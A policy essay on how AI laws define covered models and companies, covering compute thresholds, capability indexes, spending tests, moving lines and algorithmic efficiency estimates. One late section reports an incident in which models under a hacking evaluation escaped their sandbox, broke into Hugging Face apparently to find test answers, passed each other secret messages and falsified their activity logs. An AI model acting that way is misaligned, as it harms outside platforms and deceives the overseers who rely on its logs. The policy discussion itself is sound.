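No enacted law is known to use time horizon, but the EU's AI Act does let regulators use "indicators and benchmarks" to classify a model as having high-impact capabilities, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Fenwick therefore doubts that a developer could safely escape the Act by distilling a large model into a student model trained with just under 10^25 operations. The Act sets no score that a model must reach, so the capability test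 works as a standard rather than a rule like the compute threshold.

The most developed proposal for a capability line is a California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026). The initiative would have created a state commission to define a "Frontier Capability Threshold" by regulation. The commission would have had to review the threshold at least once a year, and within 90 days of evidence that it was missing dangerous systems. The measure would have applied only to companies that also had substantial AI research in California and met two of six tests of scale, such as a valuation above $10 billion.

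Until the commission acted, a system would have met the threshold by exceeding 10^26 operations, passing the licensing exams for at least three of five listed professions, or working autonomously for more than 48 hours on complex tasks. The 48 hours count how long the machine runs, so they are not a time horizon. An agent that spent three days on an afternoon's work would have met that test, even though one that finished two weeks of human work in six hours would not have.

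The text also shows how much a capability line can depend on later decisions, since it allowed the commission to define the "capability" threshold by training compute. It exempted models whose weights the developer had released under an open license, so it could have treated two equally capable systems differently. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the new commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties on the companies it regulated.

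In Congress, the first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, covered models above 10^26 operations and let a regulator adjust the figure (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). A newer draft, the SAFE AI Act, gives measured capability a larger role. It would let the government limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or the inputs used to develop those models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A limit on capability growth wouldn't determine which companies the law covers, but the government would need a dependable measure of capability to enforce it.

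Companies have used capability lines for longer than legislators have. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes safety policies in which a company promises to have stronger security or other safeguards in place if its models reach a stated ability. Most of these lines concern one danger, as OpenAI's levels for biology and cybersecurity do. Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a checkpoint for the ability to complete a range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which is much closer to a time horizon.

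A company writes these lines itself, usually runs the tests, and can revise the policy afterwards. This is easier than writing a statute. It gives a legislature some worked examples, but little evidence that the lines remain reliable when a company wants its model to fall below them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to time horizon as a general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests it as a way for the government to track capabilities while limiting how fast companies advance them.

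The statistical method resembles the one behind time horizon but doesn't use human timings. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is σ(α × (C − D)). The method estimates all of these values together from the published scores, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

For example, suppose every slope is 1, and model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Since σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(−1) is about 0.27, the hard benchmark is one unit harder than the easy one. If model Y is tested only on the easy benchmark and model Z only on the hard one, and both score 50%, then Z is one unit more capable than Y, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

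This makes the index broader than METR's tasks, which come mainly from software work. The index can also add new and harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. But its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning scores to two models, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A law could put its line at 150, but it would also have to specify which benchmarks count and whether adding new ones may change older models' scores.

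One weakness of using a broad average in safety law is that a model that is unusually good at designing toxins but mediocre at everything else would get a mediocre score. Hooker's proposed index tries to avoid this by including specialized tests for whatever dangers the government is worried about.

Lifland and colleagues want some of the benchmarks to be private, so that developers can't prepare their models for them. Their plan for limiting automated AI research would cap the capability of the models that companies use for that research. But their best guess at a workable version uses a simpler measure, the model's age, and allows only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

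## The case for covering companies by size, or for a line that moves

Unlike a test based on a model's age, a fixed compute or capability threshold does not adjust automatically as time passes. Some critics would therefore apply the law to companies above a certain size rather than to models above a threshold. Others would keep a threshold for models but revise it as the technology changes.

### Covering the company instead of the model

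Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a detailed case for covering companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Under entity-based regulation, the law covers a company because of some fact about it, such as how much it spends on AI research, and its duties can then extend to all its risky activities. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they say a law could count spending on compute alone. Ball also writes Hyperdimensional, so its criticisms of compute thresholds are not independent of the paper's.

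The main argument for covering companies by size is that much of the danger lies in what a company does, not in any single model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with little compute. Or it might pair a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology with a much weaker model that has it. An inspector who examined each model separately could miss all three dangers.

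American law regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, but approves drugs product by product. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to what can happen after a sale. Nothing a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory is likely to make it riskier, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI services are more like the bank's products, because keeping them safe takes continuous monitoring.

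Covering companies also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a law that requires a safety report for each new model has to specify which changes make a model new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its systems.

A spending threshold remains stable as efficiency improves because it doesn't depend on how much capability each computing operation produces. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research is covered whether the money goes to pre-training, reinforcement learning or a search for better algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given model, a company competing at the frontier will probably spend the savings on a better model.

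Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a threshold based on companies to need revision much less often than one based on models, because the leading companies change more slowly than their products. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. At 3% inflation, a dollar threshold loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months.

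Industry growth causes more drift than inflation does. A company that spends $400 million a year on AI research and doubles its budget annually will pass $1 billion in about 16 months, even if it stays well behind the leaders.

### Size tests in current laws and bills

Under the state laws, a company's size, measured by revenue, matters only if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same structure but adds spending as a factor and includes a third tier.

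| Law or proposal | Compute test | Size test |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, "large" developers | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Above 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Above 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
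| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | Over $1 billion a year spent on general-purpose AI research |

The bill counts training compute much as California's law does. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's size, would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

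The bill grew out of a June 2026 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which defined large developers by annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The change from revenue alone to revenue and spending matters most for unusual companies. For example, a young laboratory might earn $10 million a year, spend $2 billion a year of investors' money and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under California's law, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would also leave it out of the large tier, because its revenue over three years is only $30 million, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's text would cover it.

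A carmaker with $30 billion in annual sales might train one model just above 10^26 on an AI budget of $300 million a year. California would treat it as a large frontier developer because of its car sales. Its AI spending would be $100 million short of the FRONTIER Act's large tier and far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's line. Spending is a better guide than revenue for identifying companies doing ambitious AI research.

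A draft statute by Ball includes a different measure of size, an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States. Like revenue, users mostly come after a release, so counting them would miss a laboratory that kept its most powerful model for its own use.

### What a size test misses

A company could try to stay under a spending line by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with this in banking, bankruptcy and labor law by treating connected companies as one. The FRONTIER Act and California's law both count a company together with its affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be unusually obvious because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

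Deciding which spending counts may cause more trouble. Their text includes only research meant to produce broadly capable models whose reasoning is comparable to or better than typical human thinking, and lawyers could argue at length about which research qualifies. Research spending is also hard to measure when the same equipment serves customers. A company that spends $1.5 billion on computing and, by its own estimate, uses 60% of it to serve customers would count only $600 million as research.

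The most serious gap in a spending line is that it misses small companies with dangerous models. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to build, nearly all of it for compute, and the compute needed then halves every eight months. Two years later, another company could build an equally capable model for about $125 million, far below a $1 billion line. Starting from an open-weight model might cut its costs much further. A spending line therefore works well for monitoring the leading developers but becomes steadily worse at containing a particular ability.

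Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves and admit they have no very good answer to it. They argue that even if dangerous abilities spread widely, the leading companies will still pose distinctive risks that justify special rules. For everyone else, they consider strict limits on possessing powerful models, but they worry that these would threaten personal liberty and doubt that they would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing massively in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

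### Moving the line down or up

A legislature that prefers to regulate models can keep a compute line and move it. The direction depends on what the law is for.

If the law is meant to cover a particular level of capability, the line has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The usual way to express this is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the formula is

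effective compute = actual training compute × 2^(m / 8),

where m is the number of months since the base date. After two years the multiplier is 2^3, or 8. A model trained then with 1.25 × 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 10^26, and a law that set its line at 10^26 of effective compute would reach it.

If the law is meant to cover only frontier models, the line has to rise as the largest training runs grow. A relative threshold does this by covering, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. Forecasts by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning suggest that such a line would cover a roughly steady number of new models each year.

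The two lines separate quickly. The table starts both at 10^26 and assumes that efficiency doubles every eight months and that the largest run grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler used.

| Years after the law passes | Line that follows a fixed capability | Line that follows the frontier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 11 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 128 |
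| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^28 | about 16,000 |

A model trained with 10^26 operations two years after the law passes would have eight times the compute needed for the capability that first worried the legislature, but only a sixteenth of what the frontier line requires. The law should cover this model if its purpose is to guard against that capability, but probably not if its purpose is to examine unfamiliar systems. No single compute line can serve both purposes, and slower rates of change would only delay the conflict.

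A law could use both lines and attach different duties to each, but the duties at the lower line would have to become very light. After four years, the drop in that line and cheaper hardware would cut the cost of reaching it from Heim and Koessler's $70 million to about $300,000. Many university departments could then cross it, but few could afford an annual audit.

Each kind of moving line also has a practical problem. Effective compute can't be calculated from a company's records alone, because someone first has to estimate how much better current methods are. The eight-month figure is an average for language models, but a new training method may help far more with mathematics than with biology. Finding the right multiplier for a particular danger requires testing models built with old and new methods, and a regulator who can do that may as well use the test results directly.

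A relative threshold depends on what a developer's competitors do. If the largest run is 10^27 operations and the threshold is a tenth of that, a developer that starts a run of 2 × 10^26 will expect the law to apply. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold will be about 2.8 × 10^26 nine months later, and the finished model will be exempt. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which the company that trained it may prefer to keep secret.

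### Powers to revise the threshold

The European Commission has the broadest power. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which Fenwick quotes, directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

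The article allows the line to move in either direction but doesn't settle which is right. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a line that tracks a fixed capability. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a line that rises with the frontier. As of December 2026, the Commission is not known to have used this power to change the 10^25 figure.

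The California Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature. Each year it must recommend whether to update three definitions, and the statute sets a goal for each. According to the department, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are also well resourced. These goals favor raising the threshold over time. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise presents the review as a guard against "scope creep" as more models cross 10^26.

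The statute also lists what the department must consider:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, matching any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can find out before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to decide who is covered
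- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three criteria favor compute or spending over measured capability, which nobody can test before training a model. So the department could easily recommend a higher compute figure, but a proposal to replace compute with a time horizon would do badly on them.

Legislators considered giving officials more power to update the definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation so that the law would keep up with the technology, according to the California State Assembly. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opposition, which fits LawAI's warning that update mechanisms tend to drop out of bills. A version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have had a state agency redefine covered models by regulation every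 year, with a board's approval. The governor's experts asked for thresholds that were "flexible and readily updated" in their March 2025 draft, as quoted in *From Veto to Victory* by the law firm BCLP.

The department accepted public comments until June 2026, but its first report is not yet due, so the review has changed nothing so far. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature from January on the governor's separate November 2026 recommendations.

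Under the first version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and apply only to duties arising later.

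This one-way power conflicts with the bill's criteria. The official is supposed to set each threshold so that it covers only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. If those gains made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the criteria would require a lower threshold, but only Congress could set one. The states couldn't easily fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

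A power to raise thresholds protects companies from duties that are no longer justified. During the 1990s, the United States repeatedly raised the speed above which its export controls applied to computers, as ordinary machines became faster. But raising a threshold sensibly takes staff who can judge which models are dangerous. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office only through a definition, whereas the June draft had authorized $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts.

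Nobody has used the power, because the bill is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists it as introduced on 23 July 2026 and pending in committee. Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version in November, and Hashim and colleagues report that it leaves stronger state laws in place.

Another bill in Congress would give officials less freedom. Its compute line is also 10^26, and the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

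A line can also move without any official deciding to move it. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that restricted exports of advanced AI models' weights. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers kept the weights private, but it exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. Releasing a better open-weight model would therefore have narrowed the rule.

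That design suits an export control, which achieves little by withholding something a rival can already download. It would suit a general safety law less well, because releasing one dangerous open-weight model would end the duties of every company with a slightly weaker closed model, even though those closed models could do as much harm as before. The exemption was never tested in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it.

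### The proposal for a moving capability definition

Michelle Lopes Maldonado argued for a moving definition in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Like Hooker, Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold, which no model on the market had reached when the Biden administration chose it. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will be above it by 2030. Maldonado also warns that distillation lets capable models stay below the threshold.

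Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI, redefine frontier models. The center would consult companies, base the definition on the capabilities that create the risks these laws address, and update it regularly. A single federal definition would also prevent state definitions from diverging.

Maldonado wants the category to cover relatively few models and also to be defined by dangerous capabilities. These aims conflict once dangerous capabilities become common. The federal office would then have to decide which aim comes first, which is a decision about the law's purpose rather than a technical one.

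The article has no known direct reply, but Ball and Ramakrishnan had set out the main objections a year earlier. Like Epoch AI, they doubt that regular updates can make a compute threshold work. A definition based on dangerous capabilities requires agreement on what those are and how to measure them, which is much of what the law is supposed to help people find out. Some of these capabilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect.

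They also point out that if the law applies only to developers whose models turn out to be dangerous, developers have an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding any could bring the developer under the law.

The incentive problem is serious, but making testing compulsory would remedy it. The law would then need another way to decide which companies have to test. Spending on AI research is a reasonable choice because a company knows its budget in advance. Measured capability could determine which further duties apply.

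That arrangement would still leave out a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan cautiously allow for an additional rule covering developers of any size whose models clearly show certain highly dangerous abilities. Such a rule could cover the small company, but only after somebody had tested its model.

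## How far a fixed compute line has drifted

A small company can build a dangerous model cheaply only if the compute needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling. The same fall determines how quickly a fixed compute line loses coverage. Suppose an ability takes C0 operations to reach today, and better methods halve that amount every h months. After t months, the number of operations it takes is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h).

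If the halving time h is eight months, an ability that first needed 10^26 operations needs 5 × 10^25 after eight months and 2.5 × 10^25 after sixteen. A tenfold fall takes h × log2(10), or about 27 months.

The Biden administration's order introduced the 10^26 figure on 30 October 2023. California's law took effect with the same number 27 months later, in January 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, 10^25 operations could by then achieve roughly what took 10^26 when the order appeared. At that rate, a law meant to hold the 2023 level of capability constant would have needed a line of about 3.7 × 10^24 operations by December 2026, 27 times lower than the original.

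### Estimates of the halving time

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), for which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The results measure how well each model predicted the next word in two standard bodies of text. The researchers fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the date, which allows each parameter or word of training text to improve predictions more in later years. They calculated the halving time from the size of that term, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

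Older work on images found slower progress. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses the same figure and warns that a static line will miss efficient new models while still flagging older, inefficient ones. Sixteen months is probably too slow for language models, since it lies outside the range Ho and colleagues found.

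*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues, is a more serious challenge to the eight-month figure. Earlier work implied that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and his colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed individual improvements from small models to measure how much compute each one saved. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other papers that the rest added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

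The researchers then compared LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM is an older network that reads text one word at a time, and the transformer is the design that nearly all current language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. With that effect included, the researchers could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

If a hypothetical new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of four at 10^22 operations, and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, then it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 64 at 10^26. A single halving time can't describe both scales. Small models show a gain of under 100-fold over 11 years, which means the compute needed halved every 20 months or more slowly, while a 6,930-fold gain over the same period means it halved about every ten months.

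This makes the past a less reliable guide for legislators. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, six years before the first model above 10^25 FLOP. If progress came largely from one design change, it may slow until someone finds another, and then a fixed compute line could suddenly lose as much coverage as it would otherwise lose over several years.

In *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson analyzed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They found that differences in training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Behind the frontier, better methods substantially reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They also found that a single company can train two models whose efficiency differs more than 40-fold. Training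 compute is therefore a much better guide to which model is best than to which models have passed a given level of ability.

Other estimates put the halving time below eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and another group of colleagues, uses the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds rates of improvement somewhat higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Aaron Scher's LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is a quick analysis of how efficiently developers match a capability that somebody else has already reached. A sixtyfold yearly improvement would halve the compute needed every two months.

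| Estimate | Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years for an ability that needs 10^26 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, catching up | 2 months | 7 months | 3 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), fast end | 5 months | 17 months | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), best estimate | 8 months | 27 months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), slow end | 14 months | 47 months | 3 × 10^25 |
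| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 months | 53 months | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 20 months or more | 66 months or more | 4.4 × 10^25 or more |

A fixed line loses coverage under all of these estimates. A legislature that wanted to revise the line before it was off by a factor of ten would have seven months under the fastest estimate and more than five years under the slowest. The fastest estimate is hard to apply to law because a developer catching up can learn from the models it is trying to match, sometimes by copying their outputs.

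### Copying a larger model

Distillation can move a capable model below the line even if training methods stop improving. The student model learns the probabilities that a teacher model gave to every possible next word, rather than only which word came next in a text. This gives the student much more information per word, so it learns faster. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models this way, from a larger model called Behemoth.

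Making such a student takes computation for training it, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the probabilities. Suppose a teacher with 2 trillion parameters and a student with 200 billion each process 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives the following totals.

| What the law counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.8 × 10^25 | No |
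| Also running the teacher over the student's text | 7.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Also training the teacher | 2.6 × 10^26 | Yes |

Only the last method puts the student over the threshold, but it would also put a model small enough to run on a phone above 10^26 if that model had learned from the same teacher. The law would then cover nearly every product derived from a large model, including many that can do very little.

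A company that trains both models is a frontier developer under California's law because of the teacher, regardless of the student. The gap is larger when a different company trains the student. That company might collect millions of answers from a commercial service and train its own model on them without coming near 10^26 operations.

Distillation needs a strong teacher model, however. If a dangerous ability first appears in a very large model, a compute line can cover that model, though the distilled copies that follow will fall below the line. This is tolerable if the law aims to give the government early notice of new abilities, but the line does little to keep an ability out of circulation.

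Laws also leave out some of the compute used to prepare for training. Reinforcement learning often depends on a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts of the model being trained. Epoch AI points out that building a reward model can require millions of sample answers, and that current compute rules don't count this work. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, it took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

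### More computation for each answer

Even a perfect count of training compute would miss the capabilities a model gains after release. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better with tools than without them, although its training was the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, likewise lets a Claude model do more by connecting it to files, databases and other software.

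A developer can also train a model with less computation and compensate by using more each time the model answers. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, 2023) surveys several techniques for doing this, such as making many attempts and selecting the best. It finds that a developer could typically cut training computation by about a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much per answer. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could then match one trained with 3 × 10^26, at least on tasks where these techniques work.

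The extra computation grows with use. A model with 400 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens per answer, at two operations per parameter per token, uses 8 × 10^14 operations per answer. A hundred times that is 8 × 10^16. For a service that gives a billion answers a day, the extra computation is about 2.9 × 10^28 operations a year, far more than the 2.7 × 10^26 saved in training. Someone who needs only 10,000 answers uses 8 × 10^20 operations, about three millionths of the amount saved.

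So the trade makes little sense for a mass-market product, but it is very attractive to an attacker with one hard problem to solve. This way of staying below the compute line is therefore open to the people a safety law is most meant to guard against.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, may keep models below 10^26 only temporarily where the law counts the compute it uses. Epoch AI describes how reinforcement learning raised the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Under a law that counts both, the total would rise by 20%. But Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If a developer starts at a fifth of its pre-training compute, one tenfold increase brings reinforcement learning to twice the pre-training compute. Growth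 that fast cannot last long, but while it does, it pushes models back up toward the line.

### The Claude models below 10^26

McCandlish disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. This is the most direct evidence that the line no longer covers the models at the frontier, since everything above could be true even if it still did.

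This is under-inclusion by the statute's own aims, since California meant the term "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because "most" suggests that at least one of its models crossed the line. But some duties depend on whether the particular model is a frontier model. California requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, and it requires a large developer's safety framework to cover its frontier models. Neither duty applies to a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

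The disclosure also gives a rough check on the halving times. Outside estimates put the training of Grok 3, released in February 2025, at about 4 × 10^26 operations. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must be more capable than Grok 3, and it came at most 22 months later. If its training used less than 10^26 operations, the compute needed for Grok 3's level fell at least fourfold in that time. That is at least two halvings, so the halving time was 11 months or less.

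That calculation combines the effects of better algorithms, distillation and more computation per answer. It may also overstate general progress if Grok 3 used its compute inefficiently, which is quite possible given the 40-fold differences that Mertens and colleagues found within single companies. Still, it fits the eight-month estimate much better than an estimate of 16 or 20 months.

One company's models are not enough to establish what share of the frontier the line misses, because a competitor that relies on larger training runs could have nearly all of its models above 10^26. But a rule meant to cover the frontier has a problem if it misses most of a leading developer's releases in a year.

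### Incidents that California's law did not reach

McCandlish also cited California's November 2026 report on AI safety as recognizing that recent incidents fell outside the law's line. California's law has one test for the model, based on compute, and another for the event, based mostly on harm. Whether the report supports the case against compute depends on which test an incident failed to meet.

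The best-documented incident occurred in mid-2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to outside software. They used it to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

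Mission Local reports that an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That threshold was the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which LawAI says is identical in New York and Illinois. According to LawAI, three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require actual harm. Nobody died or was injured in the hack.

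The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The official's answer is more open to dispute for this category. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and it is debatable whether a hacking test counts as such an evaluation. LawAI considers it "far from clear" that the breach triggered a duty to report.

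The emergency office would have given the same answer with a compute line at 10^25, or even 10^20, because the hack involved no death, injury or catastrophic damage. It is therefore evidence of a narrow definition of incidents, not of drift in the compute line.

The recommendations fit that reading. According to the Governor of California's announcement, the report follows dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The report proposes wider incident reporting, verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and letting the state order a shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Standards that apply to every company don't depend on a compute line, so they avoid leaving out dangerous systems that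 fall below one, but they raise the question of how demanding they should be for companies whose systems are harmless.

### How many models cross a fixed line

Growing budgets push some models above a fixed line, even as better methods let other capable models fall below it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such a line. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions observed from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

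The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in parentheses. The first two columns of figures are running totals, while the last counts only models released that year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
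| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of new models above each fixed line grows every year. Subtracting one year's median count from the next gives about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028. The number of new models above the relative line stays near 15 a year.

The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is stable because training runs of all sizes grow together. Suppose the largest run uses 20% of a year's training compute, and all the models within a factor of ten of it, including the largest, use 90%. The group's total compute is then 4.5 times that of the largest run. If its average member uses a third as much as the largest, the group has about 13 or 14 models, whether the year's total is 10^27 or 10^29. The number of models above a fixed line is not stable in this way, because models that were once the largest in the world become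 mid-sized.

The forecast has matched the available counts well so far. It puts 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, and a straight line between those figures gives 34 at mid-year. Kumar and Manning cite about 30 such models in April 2025, and Epoch AI counted 33 in June. For 10^26 FLOP, the same method gives two models by mid-April, which matches the two that Kumar and Manning cite for that month.

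These early matches test the model better than its own historical check does. All the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fall within its 90% intervals, but the researchers had used those years to fit the model, and some of the intervals are wide. For models above 10^23 in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

The forecast for 10^26 depends on 2026, when the total was forecast to more than triple with 17 new models. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this may be too high, since 17 would be a lot if other leading developers also released mostly models below 10^26. The forecast is very sensitive to the largest run's share of the year's compute, which Kumar and Manning allowed to vary from 5% to 50%. A developer that moves compute from training to answering customers would also lower the count.

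The forecast's medians are probably too low, because it relies on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out some obscure ones. Its count also differs from the number of models a law covers. The EU's rules don't apply to a model available only in China, and it was uncertain whether they would apply to image and video generators. But a company that modifies someone else's large model might acquire duties of its own.

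This growth makes the 10^26 line over-inclusive for a law meant to cover only frontier models, because most of the 81 models forecast for the end of 2028 will be old or ordinary by then. The line would also miss a model that was more capable than all of them but trained efficiently enough to stay below it. The growth is not a fault in a law meant to cover every model with a fixed dangerous ability.

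### The dispute over 10^25

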